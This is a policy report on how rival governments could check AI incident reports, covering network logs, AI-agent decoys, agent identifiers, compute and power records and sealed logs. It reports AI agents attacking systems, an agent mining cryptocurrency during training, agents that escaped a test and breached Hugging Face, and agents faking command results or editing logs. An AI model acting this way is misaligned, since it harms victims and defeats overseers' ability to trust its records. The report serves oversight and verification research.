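The most basic record is the connection log. Each entry gives the addresses of two computers, the time and the amount of data they exchanged, but not the content, much like an itemised phone bill. *Building AI defenses at scale*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports that AWS analyses more than 400 trillion network flows a day.

| Record | What it contains | Who holds it | How a foreign government could lawfully get it |
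|---|---|---|---|
| Connection log | Addresses, times and amounts of data | Internet providers, cloud companies and the networks at either end | From its own country's networks, or with the holder's consent |
| Domain look-up | The site names that a computer asked for, such as example.org | Whoever runs the look-up service, usually an employer or internet provider | As above, though some firms sell pooled data |
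| Firewall alert | A connection that broke a security rule | The owner of the network | With the owner's consent |
| Abuse report | A complaint that a rented server has attacked someone | The cloud company and whoever complained | From victims in its own country, or with the company's consent |
| Internet-wide scan | Which machines answer a connection, and what software they run | Anyone who runs a scan or buys the results | By buying the results, without anyone else's consent |
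| Decoy server | Everything an intruder does on it | The owner of the decoy | By running its own |

Records inside the other country are harder to get. American law generally lets cloud companies voluntarily give foreign governments connection records, but not the contents of messages. Since 2025, a separate rule has restricted transfers of bulk personal data to China. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, so Washington would in effect need Beijing's approval to get logs from Alibaba Cloud. The two countries have an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases, but requests under it can take months.

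Intelligence agencies can collect some of these records without consent, by tapping cables or breaking into network equipment. These methods are national technical means, like spy satellites, except that breaking into equipment violates the law of the country where it is located.

Companies already pass some of this information to each other quickly. AWS once used its decoys to find the servers controlling a network of hijacked machines that was launching 15 to 20 attacks an hour. It blocked those servers' addresses and used the data to contact others about them. AWS says its firewall service starts turning new decoy data into protective rules within 30 minutes. By contrast, OpenAI's email to Australia about the Medicare breach went unread until the next day.

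The company that runs an attacker's model may have the best records of the attack. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations, and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to another IAPS study (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). Because the campaign ran on its model, Anthropic, an American company, could follow the whole of the alleged Chinese operation, while each victim could see only its own part.

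Mittelsteadt and colleagues doubt that this advantage will last. Attackers have already combined models from different companies, including in an attack on the Mexican government, and no provider can monitor a model that runs on the attacker's own machines. They propose a global exchange where AI developers and cloud companies would pool their alerts, but Chinese and American companies probably wouldn't both join without approval from their governments.

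### Telling an AI agent from a person or a script

Records are not enough unless someone recognises an AI system's work in them. On 3 December 2026, AWS described an example involving a decoy that posed as a server giving AI models access to outside tools. Some of the fake tools appeared to hand out cloud passwords. According to Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, a visitor picked out the password tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. Within ten seconds, it had tested the passwords and opened a second connection.

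The visitor carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds, with no syntax errors. AWS still had only "moderate confidence" that it was an autonomous agent. A person would have needed longer to understand unfamiliar tools, and a fixed script would not normally be able to use them, but a carefully written script could have been as fast.

The visitor's flexibility seems better evidence than its speed. It tried five ways of copying data out of the decoy, and *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) reports that it changed method as soon as one failed.

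Very high speed can even point away from a language model. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* examines a 16-day AI-run intrusion involving four cloud accounts. At one point the intruder sent 56 commands in 141 milliseconds, or one every 2.5 milliseconds. That is too fast for a person typing, and a model could hardly have chosen the commands one at a time. A program presumably sent them as a batch, and a person could have written that program.

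Parallel sessions are also weak evidence of AI involvement, because ordinary attack software has long hit thousands of machines at once. That software usually does the same thing to each machine, so many simultaneous sessions that each adapt to a different target would be more suspicious. However, an observer would need records from several victims to notice the pattern.

The most precise clues to a model's identity come from what it writes. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoys that ask for some writing before they hand over anything valuable. One poses as a desk that approves technical changes and asks an intruder for several texts, including a plan for making the change and another for undoing it. Some decoys also ask the intruder to name its model. If the intruder gives no credible answer, the system breaks the writing into short runs of letters, compares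 them with samples from known models and picks the closest match.

The system named the right model out of 15 candidates at least 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. Another decoy had four candidates for the *harness*, the software that turns a model's decisions into actions, and identified the right one in 92 per cent of runs. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still provided useful evidence of their identity.

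Every attacker in these experiments was an AI agent, so the results don't show how often the system would mistake a person for one. The system also picks the closest model in its database. If a laboratory's secret research model attacked the decoy, as in the Hugging Face case, the system would probably name some other model. Even a correct answer identifies only the product, so linking the attack to an operator or a government is a separate problem.

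### Results from decoys built for AI agents

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, runs decoys to detect AI agents among ordinary attackers. The decoys look like badly secured servers but contain hidden instructions to any language model that reads them. Palisade's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* notes that conventional attack software can't follow such instructions. Palisade counts any visitor that does follow them as a potential AI agent. The decoys also measure how quickly the visitor replies. If the timing fits a language model better than a person, Palisade counts the visitor as a confirmed AI agent.

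Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* reports that the decoys had recorded 16,629,593 interactions by December 2025. These included 14 potential AI agents, three of them confirmed, or one potential agent for every 1.2 million interactions. The rate had barely changed since the first three months, when *Hunting for AI Hackers* reported 7,584,034 interactions, with seven potential agents and one confirmed, or one potential agent for every 1.1 million interactions.

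Six of the 14 potential agents connected from India and four from Thailand. None connected from China or the United States, although those countries accounted for 29 per cent of all recorded threats. These locations are weak evidence about who was responsible, because an IP address identifies only the last machine in a chain of connections.

These figures are a year old, and agents have become much more capable since. The figures were probably too low even then. Developers increasingly train models to ignore instructions from strangers, so a newer agent might read the hidden text and carry on. A decoy on the open internet also mostly attracts attackers who try every address they can find, and an agent with a particular target would have no reason to visit it.

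Decoy systems run by AWS logged 6.2 million attempts to exploit flaws in AI software in the third quarter of 2026, about nine times as many as in the first. These were attacks on AI software rather than by it, and people or ordinary scripts may have carried out most of them.

A government that wants to check on a rival can run decoys without anyone's permission, and most visitors to them are suspicious because legitimate users have little reason to connect. However, decoys cover only a small share of the internet. AWS has tens of thousands of decoy sensors, while IPv4, the older and still widely used form of internet address, allows for about 3.7 billion public addresses. If AWS had 37,000 sensors, they would occupy one address in 100,000, and an agent that attacked 100 addresses at random would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting one. Decoys inside likely targets, such as hospitals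 and ministries, should have a better chance of being attacked.

### Identifiers for agents

Agents would be much easier to recognise if they identified themselves. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend *agent identifiers*, digital credentials that an agent would present whenever it dealt with an outside service. Each credential would contain a permanent number, a cryptographic signature to make forgery difficult, and a description of the agent, including its model, its permitted tasks and the organisation responsible for it. A registry would issue, verify and cancel credentials.

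One example is a fictional hospital that uses an agent to submit insurance claims. The insurer's computers can identify the agent as Agent85CTQ and confirm that the hospital authorised it and that it may only submit claims. If it began looking through other patients' records, the insurer would know straight away that something was wrong and whom to call.

Existing schemes fall short of this. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, for example, can confirm that an agent belongs to a particular organisation but doesn't distinguish between that organisation's agents. The proposed system would be of little use until a good share of agents had identifiers, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues would start by requiring them in critical infrastructure. They want governments to agree on compatible standards before companies settle on rival ones.

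Identifiers seem better suited to accidents than to attacks. A company whose customer-service agent malfunctions abroad would have no motive to leave off the identifier, whereas criminals running a model on their own machines would not apply for one. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face fall between these two cases, because a developer might not think to register an agent that runs on an internal research model. An identifier also doesn't show whether someone has hijacked the agent carrying it.

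### How organisations learn of breaches

Companies have looked for human intruders in their networks for decades, and their track record suggests how much a victim's own logs are likely to reveal. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the breaches the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025.

| How the organisation first learned of the breach | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 43% | 52% |
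| An outside organisation | 43% | 34% |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% |

Even after a marked improvement, nearly half of these organisations learned of the breach from someone else. Attackers often announce themselves because they want a ransom, but spies and malfunctioning AI agents have no such reason to reveal themselves.

Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days in cases of espionage and those involving North Koreans who had obtained jobs as remote IT workers. Someone who steals a model's weights would probably behave more like a spy than an extortionist. If so, a government that notified its rival as soon as it learned of the theft might still do so four months after it happened.

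By that time, some of the evidence may be gone. Mandiant found that intrusions using one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, while organisations typically keep logs for only 90 days. Some intruders also wipe logs. Mandiant advises its clients to copy logs immediately to a central store and to raise an alarm if a machine stops sending them.

These figures leave out breaches that nobody has found, so the true delays are likely to be longer. They also mostly describe human attackers. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when AI became the direct cause of breaches. A clumsy AI agent may be easier to notice than a patient spy, although the Australian authorities apparently missed the agent in the Medicare portal.

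### Ten incidents in a million sessions

Suppose a government could monitor a million sessions in which AI agents use outside computers, and ten of these are real incidents. Its detector catches 99 per cent of real incidents and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of harmless sessions. The detector would produce about 10 true alerts (10 × 0.99) and 1,000 false ones (999,990 × 0.001), so only about one alert in a hundred would be real.

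In general, the share of alerts that are real is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of sessions that are real incidents, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When *π* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *d*. A detector that caught every incident would find only a tenth of an incident more, on average, and would still raise 1,000 false alarms.

| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
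|---|---|---|---|
| The detector above | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The same, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Two independent detectors that must both raise an alarm | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| One detector, on 1,000 sessions that include all ten incidents | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |

The third row shows why Palisade Research requires two tests before it confirms an agent. But real tests are rarely fully independent. A harmless but unusually fast program might set off both, and the number of false alarms would then be well above one.

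The fourth row is the most relevant to a notification duty because it covers the case where a detailed notice from the rival has let investigators set aside nearly all the other traffic. The detector is then quite reliable for checking the report, though it was almost useless for finding incidents. Similarly, a system that names the right model 90 per cent of the time is helpful once investigators have an attack to examine, but it would mislabel 100,000 sessions if run on a million.

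Identifiers could also narrow the search. If 900,000 of the million sessions had valid credentials and the government excluded them, it would face 100 false alarms instead of 1,000. But it would miss any incident caused by an agent with valid credentials, which might well include an accident at a reputable company.

AI may make false alarms faster to investigate. AWS reports that an AI system has cut the average time its engineers spend analysing security logs from six hours to seven minutes. The 1,010 alerts in the example would take 6,060 hours to investigate at six hours each, but about 118 hours at seven minutes each. A government could manage that workload, at least for records it could read.

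False alarms waste analysts' time, and between rival states they can do more harm. If Washington asked Beijing about a thousand incidents that never happened, Chinese officials would soon stop answering. A sensible government would ask about only its few strongest cases and would have to accept leaving out some real ones.

### Where network records run out

Encryption hides the content of most internet traffic. A network operator might see that a laboratory's server sent a hospital two gigabytes of data but not what the data contained. The hospital can usually read its own side of the exchange, so victims' logs tend to be the most informative, as Hugging Face's were.

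Many incidents produce no traffic that an outsider could record. An escape that ends inside the developer's network appears only in the developer's logs, as the firewall alerts about Alibaba's ROME agent did. If an agent in Shanghai attacks a company in Beijing, the traffic may never leave China. Foreign sensors are most effective for incidents that cross a border, but the foreign victim of such an incident often already has some evidence.

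Even a government with good evidence may be reluctant to show it. In December 2014 the United States blamed North Korea for an attack on the film company Sony Pictures but released few technical details, and many independent security experts were unconvinced. The New York Times reported the following month that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks for years. Publishing that evidence would have shown North Korea where to look for the intruders. An American official who knew from a tapped cable that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of an AI agent might well say nothing for the same reason. Decoys and commercial scans avoid this problem because their owners can show the results to anyone.

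A state that discovers covert monitoring can also mistake it for preparation for an attack. The access that lets an agency read a network's logs will often let it damage the network too, and the other side can't tell which it intends. In 2024 American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of maintaining hidden access to critical infrastructure in the United States so that they could disrupt it in a crisis. If Beijing had replied that it was only watching for AI accidents, Washington would probably not have believed it. If either side broke into the other's networks to check that it was reporting honestly, the intrusion could cause the kind of misunderstanding that the reporting channel was meant to prevent.

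Scans and decoys are less provocative, though a scan can look like preparation for an attack. The two governments could reduce that risk by telling each other which addresses they scan from. They have no agreement like the one in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and exchanging short lists of addresses would be a modest first step.

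## Compute and power records as a check on reports

An AI agent that never leaves its developer's network sends no traffic past foreign sensors, but the chips it runs on still draw power and give off heat. *Compute records* show which chips ran which jobs, for whom, when and for how long. A government that could see these records for a rival's data centres, or measure their power use, might learn of incidents that network telemetry misses.

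Researchers have worked on this kind of monitoring for several years, but to let states check each other's compliance with possible limits on training powerful AI models. Such training takes enormous amounts of computing, while an accident may involve very little.

### Outside the data centre

Analysts can estimate how much power a large data centre could use by counting its cooling units in satellite photographs. Infrared images show whether the centre is giving off heat. Grid records, if a foreign government can get them, show how the centre's power use changes from hour to hour. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, lists these methods among ten ways to check on a state that may be hiding something.

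| Method | What it examines | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Nobody's |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | An insider's |
| Energy monitoring | The power that a site draws | Nobody's, if spies can get the grid data |
| Customs data | Shipments of chips and other hardware | Nobody's in the suspected state |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases and payments | Nobody's in the suspected state |
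| Data centre inspections | The size of a site and the equipment in it | The suspected state's |
| Chip factory inspections | How many chips a factory makes, and of what kind | The suspected state's |
| Developer inspections | Staff, documents, training records and code | The suspected state's |
| Chip location tracking | Where each advanced chip is | Chip makers' |
| Chip-based reporting | Whether a chip is doing forbidden work | Chip makers' |

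All ten methods are meant to detect forbidden training runs, forbidden data centres or both. A state could evade the outside methods by putting a data centre underground, pumping its heat into a lake or building it inside a power station. Wasil and colleagues also warn that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

Chip sales show how much computing a country could do. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so their sales are easier to track than those of most goods. But China also makes its own AI chips, and even a perfect count of chips would not show how they were used at a particular time.

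### Through the company that rents out the chips

A cloud company that rents chips to an AI developer has much better information than a satellite. It knows who the customer is, which chips they booked, when each job started and stopped, and how much to charge.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, suggests using cloud companies as checkpoints. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would check that they had done so before providing large amounts of computing power. The Board considers this technically feasible but sets aside the political obstacles.

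The proposal resembles Article 4 of the 1971 accidents agreement, which requires advance notice of some missile launches. The proposal works for training because developers plan training in advance. Nobody gives advance notice of an accident, so the cloud company would have no missing notice to spot.

The cloud company's records could still help after an incident. Suppose Beijing reported that a Chinese developer had lost control of an agent at 2 a.m. and shut it down at 8 a.m. The cloud company could confirm that the customer's jobs ended at 8 a.m., though probably not what they had been doing. But the company might not be neutral. Alibaba's cloud business, for example, belongs to the same group as the researchers who built the ROME agent. A developer could also avoid a particular cloud company by renting chips in another country, as the Board points out.

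### On and around the chips

AI chips have counters that record their workload, temperature and power use. Operators mostly use these counters to find faults. In principle, a chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 400 kilometres from the server. A delayed reply could make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

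Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built optional software that uses such delays to estimate which country a chip is in. Trust is a bigger problem than the technology. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in chips made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. A Chinese laboratory would probably be reluctant to rely on an American chip for evidence about the laboratory's work.

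One way round this is to put the monitoring equipment next to the chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025, describe a scheme with three stages:

1. Network equipment that both states have inspected makes a digital fingerprint of all the data passing between the chips. The fingerprints go to the other state, but the data stay where they are.
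2. Later, the developer loads the data into a neutral data centre, which the two states have built and guard together. A program there confirms that the data match the fingerprints.
3. Another program tests whether the work followed the rules. The other state learns only the result, and the neutral centre deletes the data.

A second version would use *confidential computing*, a feature of some recent chips that hides data from other parties while proving which program is running. Harack and colleagues think new network equipment might take only several months of concentrated effort to design and install. Adding new features to chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and customers would have to replace their old ones.

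*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices separate from the chips, one with network taps and the other with sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. Each layer would have to show both that a state's declared computing follows the rules and that the state has no undeclared computing, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

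The sensors would measure a site's power use, which gives an estimate of how much work its chips did in a month. The declared jobs should add up to about that amount, and a large gap would suggest secret work. A trusted group of computers would also rerun samples of the declared jobs to check that the developer had described them truthfully.

Opinions differ on how soon these checks could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board asked experts about checks built into hardware, and their answers ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the chips and devices until engineers have made substantial progress, though the layers that depend on people need less preparation. Scher (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argues that physical access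 to data centres can often replace missing technology if governments allow it. Two governments that have not yet published a definition of an AI incident seem unlikely to agree soon to guard a data centre together.

### Twenty-nine days of training and a weekend's attack

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a common threshold in proposals to regulate AI. It has 100,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the maximum for an Nvidia H100. The run takes

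10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 29 days. In that time the developer uses 69 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site draws 140 megawatts throughout. A satellite or a grid operator could hardly miss it.

The attack on Hugging Face was much smaller. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. By a rough estimate, the computing cost $150,000 to $1 million at consumer prices.

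To compare this with the training run, we need to convert dollars into chip-hours. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by early August OpenAI had used 3 million chip-hours to investigate the attack. Experts told Forlini that this was probably worth about $7 million, or $2.33 per chip-hour. About 70 per cent of what the public pays OpenAI for computing is reportedly margin. If the estimate for the attack includes that margin, the computing itself cost between $45,000 and $300,000, which is roughly 19,000 to 130,000 chip-hours at $2.33 each.

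| Activity | Chip-hours | Energy at 1.4 kW per chip | Time it would take on all 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁶ operations | 69 million | 97 GWh | 29 days |
| Training run of 10²⁵ operations | 6.9 million | 9.7 GWh | 2.9 days |
| OpenAI's investigation, to early August | 3 million | 4.2 GWh | 30 hours |
| The attack, high estimate | 130,000 | 0.18 GWh | 78 minutes |
| The attack, low estimate | 19,000 | 0.03 GWh | 11 minutes |

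The attack would have used between 400 and 2,700 chips if spread over 48 hours, and drawn at most about 4 megawatts. Ordinary training can hide a change of that size. Meta found while training its Llama 3 models that a data centre's power demand could jump by tens of megawatts as chips stopped and started together. Even if these estimates are several times too low, a foreign observer with a perfect power meter would have had little reason to investigate.

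The investigation used at least 20 times as much computing as the attack, so an observer would have been more likely to notice OpenAI's response than the incident itself.

Baker and colleagues state this limit explicitly. Their proposal covers thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would use 2.9 million chip-hours, more than 20 times the high estimate for the attack. They warn that small uses of a powerful model could fall within a power sensor's margin of error. Chip features and network taps might eventually detect such uses, but only because they would show what the chips were computing.

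Even with better meters, most of these schemes could still miss an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, because they look for computing that a state has not declared, and the agents in that attack were running in a test that OpenAI had started deliberately. If an auditor had asked OpenAI to account for every chip-hour that weekend, OpenAI would have truthfully answered that the chips were running ExploitGym, but that answer would not have shown what the agents were doing during the test.

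Harack and colleagues reach a similar view about emergencies in general. They rate rules on computing in data centres as impossible to verify today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They rate systems that detect and respond to AI emergencies as only "maybe" verifiable after the same effort. Such a system would need extensive access to computations as they ran, and if it let outsiders stop a dangerous model, an enemy could use it to stop a useful one.

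### Training below the threshold

Even training runs may become harder to spot. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the state of the art.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Anthropic executive, Sam McCandlish, said that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. A run of that size takes 10,000 chips about a month, so states that adopted the lower threshold would have to watch many more sites.

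On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since clusters too small for anyone to watch might soon be enough for dangerous work. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most", so its strongest models may have used more. That is a fair correction, but the reassurance is only temporary if training keeps getting more efficient.

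### What the records could show about an incident

Compute records become more useful once an observer has a specific incident in mind, though much depends on how detailed they are. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all the computing they use and that an outside auditor check a published summary, perhaps every two weeks. For each research job, the log would list the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any AI agent that started it. The proposal is meant to slow down AI research, but the same log could help reconstruct an accident.

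When a training run stops without explanation, the cause is usually routine. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours, and most were hardware faults. A week-long halt would look more suspicious to an outsider, though a developer may also stop a run because the model isn't learning well.

Jobs that nobody authorised would be stronger evidence. If an agent started a job itself, the log that Dean and Larsen propose would record which agent started it, and an auditor could ask whether anyone had authorised the job. The log would be less useful if the agent misused a job that was already running. ROME, the Alibaba agent, apparently tried to mine cryptocurrency during its own training. A log of jobs might have shown only the training, but a detailed record of the programs on each chip might also have shown the mining.

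Copied weights are the hardest case to detect from compute and power records. A one-terabyte model fits on a single server with eight chips that have 192 gigabytes of memory each. Such a server draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars, which is too little for a satellite to detect. A thief could also find a server in many places, since the leading American AI developers together probably control less than half of the world's AI computing, according to the research group Epoch AI. A cloud company might know that a new customer had rented eight chips, but not which model was running on them.

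A developer could make a stolen copy harder to use by encrypting the weights so that only approved chips could unlock them. Baker and colleagues mention this as a possible way to keep track of every use of a dangerous model. The encryption would have to be in place before the theft, and it would fail if an insider copied the weights while they were unencrypted.

Compute records seem most valuable for checking the timeline of a self-report. OpenAI, for example, said its ExploitGym tests resumed on 7 July. Job records should show when the tests restarted and on how many chips. If a company claimed to have shut down an agent within an hour but the agent's job ran until the next morning, the records would contradict the claim. An investigator could check this without reading the model's weights or reasoning, so a government might be more willing to share such records with a rival.

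These records would still come from the company under suspicion, and an auditor would need some assurance that nobody had edited them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing, and says the company plans to let outside evaluators verify them. Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could limit the error in such figures to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried to cheat. At a site with 100,000 chips, 6 per cent is 6,000 chips, more than twice the high estimate for the attack.

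### A pause that leaves the chips busy

A developer that discovers a serious failure may stop training while it investigates. To see whether a foreign government could tell, suppose a site has 100,000 chips, divided roughly as in an example from Dean and Larsen. Research on more capable models uses 64 per cent of the chips, 7 per cent are idle, and the rest serve customers, check for misuse or do other research. If a busy chip draws 1.4 kilowatts and an idle one draws a third of that, the site draws about 134 megawatts.

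If the developer stops the research and leaves those 64,000 chips idle, the site's demand falls to 74 megawatts. Grid data would show the drop at once, and satellites might detect less heat from the cooling equipment.

But leaving 64,000 chips idle would cost about $3.6 million a day at $2.33 an hour each, so a sensible company would give them other work, such as answering more customers' requests. If this work takes 10 per cent less power than the research did, the site's demand falls only to about 125 megawatts, a drop that an afternoon of light use could easily cause.

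| Observer | If the chips stand idle | If the company gives them other work |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite or grid monitor | Sees demand fall by 45 per cent | Sees a fall of about 7 per cent |
| A cloud company renting out the chips | Sees jobs end and chips fall idle | Sees one set of jobs end and another begin |
| A monitor of traffic between the chips | Sees the traffic stop | May see the pattern change |
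| An auditor with the full job log | Sees that the research stopped | Sees that the research stopped |

The third observer might have some success, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data in sync, while serving customers mostly uses much smaller groups. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses tamper-detecting devices that could record power use and communication patterns, but notes that they can't show what the chips are computing. A company could mislead this observer, perhaps unintentionally, by training a different model on the idle chips.

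Counting idle chips can miss a large change in how a company uses its computing, even if the company hides nothing. In Dean and Larsen's example of a deliberate slowdown, the share of computing used for research on more capable models falls to about 20 per cent, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Nearly half of the computing changes purpose, but the idle share stays at 7 per cent throughout.

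Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Forlini reports that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", and that it may have taken the 3 million chip-hours for its investigation from its existing research budget. If it did, chips that had been doing research were used to search more than 7 billion logs, and power use may not have changed much. OpenAI's longer pause that autumn covered training and evaluation, so it too could have left many chips working for customers.

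Only the auditor with the job log could reliably detect the hidden pause, and even the log might not show why it happened. A company could cancel the same run because it found a dangerous flaw or because it found a cheaper way to train its model.

A government that wanted to convince its rival that dangerous work had stopped could instead have the chips switched off. At this site, a pause of 11 days, about as long as OpenAI's in the autumn, would cost roughly $40 million. The expense would make the claim more believable, because a company would be unlikely to waste that much money just to appear careful. But the rival would know only that the chips at this site were off, and a copy of the model could still be running somewhere else.

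## Sealed logs, outside investigators and insiders as checks on reports

Job records and traffic logs are better evidence if the developer can prove that nobody has edited them since the incident. A *sealed log* is a record whose digital fingerprint the developer gives to someone else when the record is made, so that later edits can be detected. Sealing a log requires only existing software, but someone still has to open the log, and people may know things that it leaves out.

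### How a sealed log works

The fingerprint comes from a *hash function*, a formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. A developer could use it as follows:

1. Its systems log each event, such as the commands an agent gave and the addresses it contacted.
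2. Every hour, a program hashes the new records and combines the results into one fingerprint.
3. The developer sends the fingerprint to the other government or a neutral body, which notes the time. The records themselves stay with the developer.
4. If a dispute arises later, the developer hands over the relevant records. The other side hashes them and compares the result with the fingerprint it holds.

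*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for recording what AI agents do, would put the fingerprints on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. A match proves that a record "existed in a particular form at or before the commitment time" and that nobody has changed it since. A timestamping service could do the same, but both governments would have to trust whoever ran it.

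The other side does not need to see the whole log. In step 2, the program can hash each record, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one fingerprint remains. For 10 million records this takes 24 rounds. To prove that one record was in the log, the developer discloses that record and 24 hashes, which total 768 bytes, and keeps the other records private. One of the 24 hashes is that of a neighbouring record. If that record were just an internet address, a rival could find it in seconds by hashing every possible address. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

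Sealing a log does not make its entries true. In at least 96 of the transcripts that METR examined at OpenAI, agents had faked the results of some commands, and a seal would have preserved the faked results. If an agent escaped at 9.05 and edited the log at 9.30, a seal applied at 10.00 would also preserve the edited version. Sealing every few seconds would leave the agent less time to edit, but an agent that controlled the logging program could write false entries from the start.

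A seal also doesn't show that a log is complete. Numbering the records reveals a later deletion, but not an event that nobody logged. The best remedy is probably for the cloud company and the network operator to seal their own logs too. If the cloud company's log showed 60 jobs and the developer's showed only 40, the developer would have to explain the difference. To hide an incident, someone would have to keep it out of all three logs within the hour, before knowing which details an investigator might later ask about.

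Investigators could also open records at random. If they can recognise a faked record when they read it, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

where *f* is the share of records that are fake and *n* is the number opened. About 7 per cent of METR's transcripts contained fakes, so opening 50 would have found one 97 per cent of the time. If the same 96 transcripts were scattered among 10 million, opening 50 would find one about 0.05 per cent of the time, and investigators would have to open some 312,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Random checks therefore work against widespread fakery but would usually miss a single bad night.

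A developer could still refuse to open the log or claim to have lost it. But it could no longer deny having kept one, and a fingerprint without a matching record would look suspicious.

### What an outside investigation needs

METR needed OpenAI's consent for its inquiry, including its seven questions and six days on site. Investigators checking a report for a rival government would need access to the original logs and to the staff who were on duty, since a log can show that an alert arrived but not why nobody acted on it. They would also need weeks or months and their own computing budget. Their findings would have to reach the rival government without edits by the company or its government.

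Air accident investigation meets several of these needs. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, but the countries where it was built and registered, and where its operator is based, can each send a representative. The lead country should publish a final report, if possible within a year. Flight recorders are much like a sealed log because the airline can't easily edit them.

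The United States and China have used this system together. In March 2022 a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in southern China, killing 132 people. American investigators joined the investigation and helped their Chinese colleagues read the cockpit voice recorder. Two months later the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials thought the flight data pointed to a deliberate act by someone in the cockpit. The Chinese government controlled publication of the findings, and more than four years after the crash it does not appear to have published a final report.

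A right to ask questions could start an investigation if the other side had to answer. The 1971 accidents agreement did not require an answer, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, to which both the United States and China belong, does. A member that receives a request for clarification must reply within 10 days. If the reply is unconvincing, the other member can demand a "challenge inspection", which the accused state cannot refuse, although three-quarters of the organisation's executive council can vote to stop it. No member has ever demanded one. A government may fear looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing, or revealing how it became suspicious.

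An AI agreement could copy this sequence. Suppose an AI agent attacks an American port and some of the evidence leads to a developer in Shanghai. The United States asks China about the attack, and China has 10 days to reply. If the reply is vague, the United States names a six-hour period, and China must open the sealed records for that period to investigators accepted by both governments. An annual limit on requests would discourage each side from using them to look for unrelated secrets. The last US–Russian treaty on strategic weapons limited each side to 18 inspections a year for similar reasons.

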